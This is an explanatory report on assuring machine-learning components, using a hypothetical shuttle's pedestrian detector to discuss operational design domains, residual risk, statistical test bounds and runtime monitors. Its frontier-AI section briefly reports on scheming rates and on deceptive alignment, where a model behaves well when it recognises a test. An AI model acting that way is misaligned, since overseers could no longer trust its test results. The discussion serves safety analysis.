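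Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLO v5 identifies as a bus. A team writing an operational design domain for a town would probably not list murals as a difficult condition, because they don't cause problems for human drivers. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle. The system kept changing its classification of her and losing the information about her path. Part of the failure lay in how the system tracked objects and warned its safety driver, so a better account of what the classifier could recognise would have addressed only some of it.

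Ryan and McDermid think that a more detailed operational design domain, more edge cases and more training data will at best close a few more gaps. They would still design the model using a human-defined domain. Engineers would then probe the trained model to find its actual domain, describe the gaps between the two, and analyse which are dangerous. They would retrain only if a gap was serious and nothing else in the system could deal with it more effectively.

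For the shuttle, the testers might take one scene and vary the rain, the person's clothes and the background until the detector fails. They might find that it works in thick fog but misses people in front of striped shop awnings. A laser scanner could then detect people on the shopping street, and the fog limit might be stricter than the detector needs. Testers who assumed that the detector struggles with the same things as a human driver would probably have spent their time on the fog.

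Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Somebody has to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety analyst can use, and they have no method for that. In the awning example, the testers found the gap only because they thought of varying the background, so their own ideas about streets still limited the search. The analysis would also need updating whenever retraining substantially changed the model's domain.

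### What a readable domain is for

A regulator can read the rule "no service when visibility is below 100 metres" and ask how the operator measures visibility, and a dispatcher can apply it. Both would struggle to use a boundary expressed as a region in a network's internal values. Werner and colleagues want the scenarios that accompany a domain to be clear to every stakeholder, whatever their technical background. Wiesbrock suggests in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a readable model of the domain can serve as a requirements document, because it records how the customer imagines the system's surroundings.

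A requirement also has to be independent of the component it is used to judge. If the engineers defined the shuttle's domain as the conditions in which the detector succeeds, the detector could never fail inside the domain, and a missed pedestrian would only show that the shuttle had left the domain. The written ODD lets people say that the manufacturer promised safe operation at dusk and did not deliver it.

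Ryan and McDermid's criticism is therefore most convincing as an objection to using the written domain as the only guide to testing. It doesn't give engineers a reason to stop writing one. The shuttle's engineers can keep the ODD as their commitment and use probing to find where the detector fails to meet it.

### Deriving the operating conditions from data

The data-derived ODD of Christensen and colleagues is another way to reduce the dependence on human guesses. They published the method in January 2026 and have since revised it. In the revised version, they build the affinity score and its threshold in five steps:

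1. Collect records and label each one as inside or outside the domain. Set some of the inside records apart for the last step.
2. Merge inside records that the instruments could not tell apart, so that an hour spent parked in identical conditions does not count thousands of times. Each remaining record becomes an anchor.
3. Place a bell-shaped affinity function on each anchor. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other anchor.
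4. Combine the functions and calculate the score at every record labelled as outside. If any score is above a set maximum, such as 0.01, take the record with the highest score, narrow the function that contributes most to it, and repeat.
5. Calculate scores for the records set apart, and choose the threshold from them. With 999 such records and a tolerance of 10 per cent for wrongly excluding valid conditions, the threshold is the 100th lowest score.

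For anchor i, with value xᵢₖ on attribute k, the affinity of new conditions x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × [(x₁ − xᵢ₁)²/vᵢ₁ + … + (xₙ − xᵢₙ)²/vᵢₙ])

Apart from a tiny minimum value, the squared width is vᵢₖ = d² × ln N × exp(−dᵢₖ/d), where N is the number of anchors, dᵢₖ is the gap to the nearest anchor along attribute k, and d is the median distance between nearest neighbours. If rain is the only attribute, with 1,000 anchors and a median gap of 0.1 mm an hour, an anchor with that gap gets a width of about 0.16 mm an hour. An isolated anchor with a gap of 0.5 mm an hour gets a width of only about 0.02, so a single outlier cannot extend the domain very far.

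Christensen and colleagues tested the method on simplified vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems, whose intended domains they already knew. They created a million validation points for each system, half spread evenly over slightly enlarged parameter ranges and half close to recorded states. In the results below, precision is the share of the method's in-domain classifications that are correct, and recall is the share of points in the domain that the method finds.

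| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Validation points inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision, at every threshold | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Recall at the threshold from step 5 | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method rarely included conditions from outside the domain, but it left out between a third and just over half of the valid points. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. Excluding those parts is cautious, but it might make a shuttle operator cancel many safe journeys. Because half of the validation points lay close to recorded states, the recall figures do not measure what share of the domain, or of operating time, the method covers.

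In another test, the researchers excluded encounters with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to go from the vertical system's domain. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of the test points from this excluded region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, which fell to 0.55 per cent after the researchers gave it examples from the region, labelled as outside the domain.

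The new method is attractive for certification because it always produces the same region from the same records, whatever their order. However, a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, ranked the points slightly better on all five synthetic domains in the comparison. The new method also performed worse with five attributes than with two. With 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it wrongly accepted 86.4 per cent of the points outside a five-dimensional domain, so the threshold needs calibrating.

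Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation: their ODD shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the shuttle drove through heavy rain for a month and the team labelled those records as inside the domain, the ODD would include heavy rain even if the detector had missed people every day. They have not tested the effect of wrong labels or changes between development and use. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, to be combined with expert judgement.

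The method also never runs the learned model. In the collision-avoidance systems, the recorded variables are the network's inputs, so the data at least describe the network's input space. The shuttle's records would contain only attributes such as rain, light and speed, so the method could not reveal the problem with the awnings.

### Comparing the data with the domain

Other researchers have recently taken the domain as given and asked whether the data represent it. The proportion of each kind of input matters because a test score is an average over the test data. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one with the numbers reversed measures 86 per cent. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Pai (2025),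 in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes the same point about aircraft components and treats a careful description of how often each input occurs as a key requirement for an ODD.

Wiesbrock adds probabilities to a readable tree of conditions. Engineers state how common each condition is and how some depend on others, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The engineers can then draw test cases according to those probabilities.

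Different measures of how well data match the intended domain can give conflicting results. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up P × ln(P/Q) over all the bands of a parameter, where P is the intended share of a band and Q its share in the data. In the paper's collision-avoidance data, the altitude differences filled about 90 per cent of the bands but clustered near zero. The divergence was 1.04, a clear fail on the researchers' own scale, yet the same data scored "good" on another measure, Cramér's V. The researchers attribute the high divergence partly to empty bands and partly to their assumption that altitude differences would spread widely, when those in real encounters also cluster near zero. EASA sets no numerical threshold for either measure.

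Their scale can also rate data too favourably. Suppose the shuttle should spend 10 per cent of its time on wet roads, but only 1 per cent of its images show them. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14, which counts as "good" although wet roads are ten times too rare in the data. Cramér's V is 0.30, which counts as "poor".

In practice nobody knows the true proportions, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, report a range instead of a single figure. They start from an expert's guess y for how often a condition occurs, give it the weight of m observations, and update it after seeing the condition k times in n observations:

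estimated frequency = (m × y + k) / (m + n)

Suppose the shuttle's engineers guess that crowds at dusk make up 1 per cent of operation, and then see none in 100 independent observations. If they give their guess the weight of 5 observations, the estimate falls to 0.05 per cent. With a weight of 20, it falls to 0.17 per cent. If the estimates vary widely with the weight, the engineers should collect more data.

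Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this on 1,600 synthetic scenarios in 32 categories and found a mismatch of less than half a per cent. That result is weak evidence about real use. The mismatch is almost proportional to the weight on the expert's guess, which implies that the "observed" frequencies were practically the same as those of the scenarios under test. The observed frequencies and the test scenarios often come from the same limited data, a problem the researchers plan to address.

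### Why completeness is hard to measure

A data set's completeness cannot be judged from the data alone, because the data do not show what is missing. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a data set includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD, and notes that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. To calculate coverage as a percentage, the team would need a list of all those possible conditions, behaviours and hazards.

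If the shuttle's engineers plot their images by rain and light, they may find none that combine low sun with more than 2 mm of rain an hour. They still have to decide whether the gap matters, because those conditions may be impossible or rare, or nobody may have gone out to photograph them. Searching for large empty regions fails in the space of pixels, because any data set leaves out almost every possible image.

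A random sample may also contain few or no examples of rare combinations of conditions. Suppose the shuttle spends 5 per cent of its time in dusk, 6 per cent in light rain, 10 per cent in the shared square and 8 per cent near a large group of people. If these conditions were independent, all four would coincide in 24 of every million images. A random sample of 100,000 images would contain two or three of these on average, and would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing none. The real number is probably lower, because fewer people stay outdoors when it rains. If the images are successive video frames, they also contain far less variety than 100,000 separate photographs.

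Some rare cases have no entry in the ODD. Ashmore and colleagues describe "small disjuncts", which are small, isolated regions of the input domain that contain only one class. Children in pushchairs with plastic rain covers might form one for the detector, since they look unlike other pedestrians. Their 2019 survey listed finding such regions as an open challenge.

Situation coverage applies the idea of structural coverage to events on the road. It measures the share of possible kinds of situation that the tests include. The result depends on how finely the team divides situations into kinds. If the team lists 40 kinds and tests 38 of them, all in daylight, coverage is 95 per cent. If it then counts each kind separately in daylight and at dusk, the same tests cover 38 of 80, or 47.5 per cent.

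The team can check its list against recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), which measures how many road contexts a route planner's training data include, describes two kinds of coverage from earlier research. The first is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is the share of the recorded driving that fits the catalogue of scenarios. If the team records a brass band marching across the square and no category fits it, the engineers learn that their catalogue is incomplete, but they learn nothing about events that did not happen during recording.

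Collecting data for every combination of conditions on the list would still leave the learned domain partly unexplored. Stefani and colleagues point out that their coverage measure applies to the described conditions and not to the network's internal representation, where very different inputs can lie close together and similar ones far apart. The shuttle's engineers could collect images for all 1,008 combinations in their ODD and still have no picture of a pedestrian in front of a striped awning.

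## Residual risk and how much evidence can bound it

Even if the shuttle's engineers collect images for every combination of conditions on their list, the detector will eventually miss someone. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all their protective measures, from the choice of training images to the speed limit. It is easy to confuse with three other quantities. The detector's error rate counts wrong outputs whether or not they could hurt anyone. Uncertainty about that rate is a gap in the engineers' knowledge, which more testing can reduce without changing the detector. Accepted risk is the amount somebody with authority has agreed to tolerate, and the residual risk may be higher.

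### A sum over situations

For a system that meets n kinds of situation, the residual risk is

R = f₁ × e₁ × h₁ + f₂ × e₂ × h₂ + … + fₙ × eₙ × hₙ

Here fᵢ is how many times an hour situation i occurs, eᵢ is the probability that the component then gives a wrong output, and hᵢ is the probability that the wrong output leads to harm. The table below applies the formula to the shuttle, using invented figures. A wrong output means the detector fails to report a person in time for the shuttle to stop, or reports a non-existent person for long enough to cause hard braking. A miss in a single video frame does not count.

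| Situation | Times per hour | Probability of wrong output | Probability of harm if wrong | Harm per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crosses in daylight | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 collision |
| Person crosses at dusk | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 2 collisions |
| Person steps out between parked vans | 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 10 collisions |
| A minute of clear road with a passenger standing | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6 falls |

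The total is 13 collisions and 6 falls per million hours. Adding the two would require judging how many falls are as bad as one collision.

The detector misses about 4 in every million pedestrians, but this average is a poor guide to the risk because people who step out between vans make up 0.2 per cent of the encounters and 77 per cent of the collisions. Halving the daylight miss rate would prevent one collision in two million hours. Slowing the shuttle to walking pace beside parked vans would prevent 15 collisions in the same time, without changing the detector, if it cut the probability of harm there from 20 to 5 per cent.

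The figures are also uncertain. Suppose the miss rate for the vans comes from 500 staged trials in which the detector missed nobody. Those trials cannot rule out a rate of 6 in 1,000, which would mean 60 collisions per million hours from this situation instead of 10.

### The zero-failure bound

The figure of 6 in 1,000 comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, the team needs enough trials that a system with failure probability p would get through them all only 5 per cent of the time:

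(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 99 per cent confidence, the team needs about 4.6/p trials. If it sees one failure, it needs about 4.7/p trials for 95 per cent confidence. The confidence level describes how demanding the test is, not the probability that this particular detector is good enough, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

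To show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands, the team needs about 30,000 trials without failure. A demand is any occasion when the system has to act, which for the detector means an encounter with a pedestrian. At 22 encounters an hour, the shuttle would meet 30,000 pedestrians in about 1,400 hours of service. But it would take 68 years to meet 30,000 people stepping out from between vans, so the team would have to stage or simulate most of those encounters.

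Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

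Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the record of bugs found and fixed to predict how often the corrected program will fail. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

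Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and fixing each one improves the program less. In one command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. They also argue that a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

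The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published the best-known version of the calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

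The limit on what tests can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, could meet their target after 16 days of testing. They expected few such systems in real-time control, where ten inputs a second is common. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to being credited with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

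### What conventional software has in place of test statistics

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary programs, so aviation relies on rigorous software development instead of a measured failure rate. In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind paraphrase, the guidance requires a very low failure probability, then allows certification on other, insufficient grounds because nobody can prove that the software achieves that probability. They admit that some people called this a caricature.

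According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating software at SIL 4, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all cases. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

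For conventional software, engineers can also use evidence that a program may contain no faults. Reviewers and proof tools look for faults, so Littlewood and Strigini treat their results as this kind of evidence rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. If engineers have good reason to believe that 40 lines of brake logic are perfect, they have less need to estimate how often those lines fail. The pedestrian detector's makers cannot argue this way, because they already know that it gives wrong outputs for some images.

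Experience also supports confidence in conventional software. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ into a claimed fact. He also acknowledges that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. But the industry's good record does not show which of its practices are responsible. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects the evidence that would help, such as how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

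The detector's makers can, however, run it on millions of recorded images at little cost. Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the correct answers then become more important. If the people who label the images overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, and the detector overlooks the same ones, the tests will count those misses as correct. The detector may also have an easier target than 10⁻⁹, since other sensors and the shuttle's fallback can prevent some of its misses from causing harm.

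### When the tests do not match the street

The zero-failure bound requires the trials to follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Suppose 1 per cent of the shuttle's encounters are of a kind missing from the tests, such as people in front of striped awnings, and the detector misses 1 per cent of those people. If it makes no other mistakes, its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, but these tests will never show a failure. After 300,000 tests, the team would claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is ten times that.

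Representative tests would probably have revealed the problem much sooner. Among 30,000 random encounters, about 300 would involve an awning and the detector would miss three people on average, so the chance of seeing no miss would be only 5 per cent. Including a few awnings is not enough, because if they appear in the tests at a tenth of their real frequency, the chance of 30,000 trials without a miss is still 74 per cent.

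The profile is also specific to a place. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Evidence from a town with wide pavements would therefore be a poor basis for predicting reliability in a town where people walk in the road. The profile could also change without any change to the shuttle, for example if a market moved to a new street.

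Trials must also be independent, which video frames are not. A camera taking ten frames a second produces 30,000 of them in 50 minutes. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, those frames contain at most 600 encounters, which support a claim of about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. Even the encounters are not fully independent, because they all took place on the same street in the same light.

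Deliberately difficult tests are still useful for finding faults. The team can combine them with a representative sample by testing each kind of situation separately and weighting the results by how often that kind occurs, as in the sum above. This method covers only the situations the team has listed, and the weights are estimates.

### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

When the engineers find the problem with the awnings, they will add images and retrain. This will produce a different detector from the one tested in the 30,000 trials. Conventional programmers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

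Retraining can change the detector's output for any image, so the team cannot confine the new tests to awnings. If the shuttles meet 10,000 pedestrians a month and the team retrains the detector every month, no version will reach 30,000 encounters in service.

The team can run the new detector on its old test images in an afternoon, but a clean result is weaker evidence if the engineers used failures on those images to choose the new training data.

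A comparison between the two versions can preserve some of the earlier evidence. The new detector can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

P(new wrong) ≤ P(old wrong) + P(new and old disagree)

If the versions agree on 30,000 fresh, representative encounters, the team can claim a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with at least 90 per cent confidence. The confidence level reflects the fact that the claim now depends on two bounds. Nobody has to label those encounters. In practice the versions will disagree on some of them, since retraining was meant to change the outputs, and people can then concentrate on labelling the disagreements.

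### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes its central idea as a weakness in the function that stays hidden until a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes it. The weakness may lie in the specification or in a component's performance. A detector that runs exactly as its programmers intended but misses someone in front of an awning fits this description.

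The standard divides scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A woman uses the marked crossing at noon | A child steps out between parked vans |
| Unknown | A brass band marches across the square, and the shuttle stops normally | Reflections from the Christmas lights hide a pedestrian |

Engineers reduce the known unsafe scenarios by improving the shuttle or by restricting where and when it runs. They reduce the unknown unsafe ones by looking for them through analysis, varied tests and driving on real streets. Finding one can raise the shuttle's estimated risk, because the estimate now includes that scenario, even though the actual risk has not changed.

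The unknown unsafe scenarios have no row, so any calculated residual risk leaves them out. The team cannot count them, but it can use the zero-failure bound to set an upper limit on their combined rate. Suppose the engineers investigate every near miss in 3,000 hours of representative driving and find no unsafe scenario missing from their list. They can then be 95 per cent confident that unlisted unsafe scenarios arise less than once per 1,000 hours, provided that their investigations would have recognised one. That limit equals 1,000 scenarios per million hours, far above the 13 collisions per million hours in the calculation, although most of these scenarios would probably end without a collision.

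### From a system target to a model's score

Engineers also need to turn an acceptable risk into a requirement they can check on a model. Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides that allowance among the parts of the system, accounts for two signs per flight, and arrives at a limit for the sign detector of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

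The detector has time to examine 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore fails when the detector misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each miss has probability p and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = C(12,7) × p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵ + … + C(12,12) × p¹²

where C(12,k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. This equals the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that misses one image in ten could thus belong to a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

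The formula assumes that misses in different images are independent. A detector that missed one sign in ten in all 12 images, and found every other sign, would also have a miss rate of 0.1 per image, but it would fail on one approach in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that successive images are correlated and uses the formula only to set requirements, which the team must then verify with realistic image sequences. One of these requirements applies the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to whole approaches, and showing that it is met with the zero-failure bound would take about 15,000 independent approaches. Pai also acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because the analysis leaves out false alarms.

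Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work in the opposite direction, from a trained classifier to its probability of failure in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell they estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in it, and λᵢ, the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The overall failure probability is

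λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Op_m × λ_m

This is the residual-risk sum without the probability of harm. Dong and colleagues estimate λᵢ by making small random changes to an input and counting the errors, so the method uses many more test cases than the original data contain. Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct label. The researchers estimate that size from the smallest distance between two data points with different labels.

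A demonstration of the method uses points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier's average error over all cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised it to 0.49 per cent, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes. The upper limit, at 97.5 per cent confidence, was also 0.49 per cent to two decimal places.

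The error on ordinary test data was 1.8 per cent, almost four times that limit. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the classifier is robust. However, they assume that their data follow the operational profile, and under that assumption the test error also estimates λ. The gap probably comes from how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the correct label for such a cell from a vote among the classifier's own outputs, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell receives a perfect score there. The narrow confidence limit does not account for this kind of mistake.

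Images have far too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers with a second network, estimate the profile from those numbers, and test a sample of small regions around the images. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects in a tank, and on a small wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which includes images altered to fool the network. Adversarial training improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. For the robot, it reduced average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and the results showed that such a large loss can cancel the benefit of greater robustness.

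For the underwater vehicle, they also traced a misclassification through a fault tree to a collision or an unsafe distance from a pipeline. They found too little data on how well human divers and remote operators do the same job to obtain a numerical target for the vehicle. The method covers only classification, leaving out where an object is, how quickly the detector finds it and whether the system keeps track of it. Its seven explicit assumptions make it more useful for comparing two versions of a detector than for supporting a figure such as 1 in 10,000.

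### Doubt about the argument itself

A narrow confidence interval can give a false sense of security if the reasoning behind it is weak. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes the failure rate that a team estimates from the rate that occurs in operation, and calls the difference between them an assurance gap. It sorts the possible doubts into four levels. For the shuttle, these would be:

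1. chance variation in what happens on the street;
2. the statistical uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials;
3. doubt about whether the trials are valid and complete evidence for the claim;
4. doubt about whether the engineers understand the situation well enough to know what evidence they need.

More trials reduce only the statistical uncertainty. Suppose the team has shown a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests were unrepresentative and the real rate is 1 in 100. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the chance that the tests were unrepresentative, so running ten times as many tests of the same kind would hardly change it.

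One remedy is to attach a separate confidence argument to each important step of the safety case. The argument gives the grounds for believing the step, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are tolerable. Some researchers go further and calculate a single confidence score for the whole case, but its inputs, like the 5 per cent in the example, are subjective. Littlewood and Strigini would still state the figure, because they regard probability as the natural way to express such doubts, and people can challenge a figure more easily than an unstated assumption.

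### Rules for accepting what remains

Once the engineers have an estimate, somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Dong and colleagues list several rules that regulators already use for other technologies, and ISO 21448 adds its own:

| Rule | What the shuttle's makers would have to show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it is worth | British law, nuclear power and other industries |
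| At least as safe as existing systems | The shuttle is no more dangerous than comparable transport | French railways; US medical devices have a similar rule |
| No worse than a human | People driving the same route would cause at least as much harm | Proposed for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | The shuttle does not significantly raise the risk of death for the people least likely to die of natural causes | Listed as a general principle |
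| Absence of unreasonable risk | The shuttle meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, for each safety goal | Road vehicles under ISO 21448 |

These rules can give different answers for the same shuttle. Suppose human drivers on its route would hit 20 pedestrians per million hours and the shuttle would hit 13. The shuttle is already better than a human driver. Under ALARP, its makers would still have to slow it down beside parked vans, since this would prevent more than half of the collisions and delay each journey by perhaps a minute. Under ISO 21448, the result depends on the criterion the makers set. If it were 10 collisions per million hours, the shuttle would fail now but pass after slowing down, which would reduce its rate to 5.5.

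The claim that the shuttle is safer than a human driver is easy to explain but hard to demonstrate. By the zero-failure bound, the operator would need 150,000 hours without a collision to show a rate below 20 per million hours. A shuttle with a true rate of 13 has only about a 14 per cent chance of running that long without one, so a vehicle that is safer than a human would usually fail the test. The makers also have to choose which humans to compare it with, since the average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. A shuttle that hits fewer people overall than a human driver could still hit more wheelchair users.

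ALARP does not require choosing a human benchmark, but it does require estimates of how much each further measure would reduce the risk, which is why Ashmore considers reliability figures important for it. Without them, the shuttle's makers could not tell whether a second camera would be worth its price. "Unreasonable" risk is the vaguest of these terms and is usable only once somebody sets a criterion. That criterion provides little protection if the manufacturer sets it after seeing the test results.

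Engineers can estimate the risk, but their expertise does not entitle them to accept it on behalf of the people in the street. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in safety engineering a "risk owner" or duty holder usually decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, while regulators, users and developers all help decide how much is tolerable. For the shuttle, the duty holder would probably be the operating company, and a regulator could refuse permission. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a strict target, society might openly set a less strict one for its first years in service. They call this a socio-political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

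### A proposal for frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues want developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to analyse residual risk in the same way. Several of these developers already plan to write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the published examples mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step.

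Under their proposal, a developer would identify hazards early, eliminate those it can, reduce the rest and record what remains for a named owner to accept. One example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer cannot eliminate this hazard because the knowledge comes from training data too large to clean completely. It can reduce the hazard by training the model on human ratings of its answers, then training it to reason about written safety rules before it responds. Some harmful answers will still get through, and training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users. The owner would have to accept both risks.

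The proposal would make clear who accepted which risk and on what grounds, and developers could adopt this part now. It does not provide a way to calculate the risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, which reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the remainder could count as accepted residual risk. The remaining rate corresponds to the probability of a wrong output in the residual-risk sum. The developer would still need to know how often the relevant situations occur in use and how often the behaviour would cause harm.

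Representative testing is also harder here than on a street. People who want to misuse a model search for requests on which its safeguards fail, so the operational profile shifts towards inputs that cause failures. Another hazard in the proposal is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and tests while pursuing other aims. If a model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test, failure-free trials would put no bound on its failure rate in use.

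Feakins and colleagues recognise that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the calculated risk appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because an owner may deploy a system once reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. But the benefit of a reduction depends on the size of the risk, so an owner who treats the harm as infinite could not call any cost disproportionate. The owner would first have to put a finite value on the harm and estimate a probability too small for any feasible number of tests to confirm.

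## Detecting and tolerating wrong outputs in operation

The shuttle's makers must design the rest of the vehicle on the assumption that the detector will sometimes be wrong. Something outside the detector must pick up the mistake, or at least the conditions that make one likely, and start a safe response before anyone is hurt. Ashmore and colleagues list this among their deployment properties as "tolerated".

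A runtime monitor picks up mistakes during operation. This is harder than it is for a tester, who can compare the detector's boxes with labels. There are no labels while the shuttle is driving, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error.

### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can check operating conditions against limits that engineers take from the operational design domain (ODD), such as rain of 4 mm an hour. Several times a second, it reads the rain gauge, light sensor and speedometer, and it raises an alarm if a value is outside its limit or a sensor has stopped reporting. The program makes only a few comparisons, so engineers can verify it as they would verify brake software. It will not react to Christmas lights, because none of the limits covers them.

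A monitor can also check the input image before the detector processes it. One simple method uses four properties: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. Engineers calculate each property for every training image, fit a curve to the values and mark off the extremes, for example the outermost 1 per cent. In operation, the monitor calculates the same properties and rejects any image with an extreme value. This method would probably catch thick fog, which removes edges, but it would accept an image of a woman carrying a mirror, because she hardly changes the averages.

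A monitor can also check values inside the model. To build a "box" monitor, engineers run the detector on its training images and record the values in a late layer of the network for every correct detection. They group these lists of values into clusters and note the lowest and highest value at each position. These ranges define a box for each cluster, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new detection lies outside every box. For example, if a cluster's values range from 2 to 5 in the first position and from −1 to 3 in the second, a detection with the values 4 and 6 lies outside that cluster's box because 6 is above 3.

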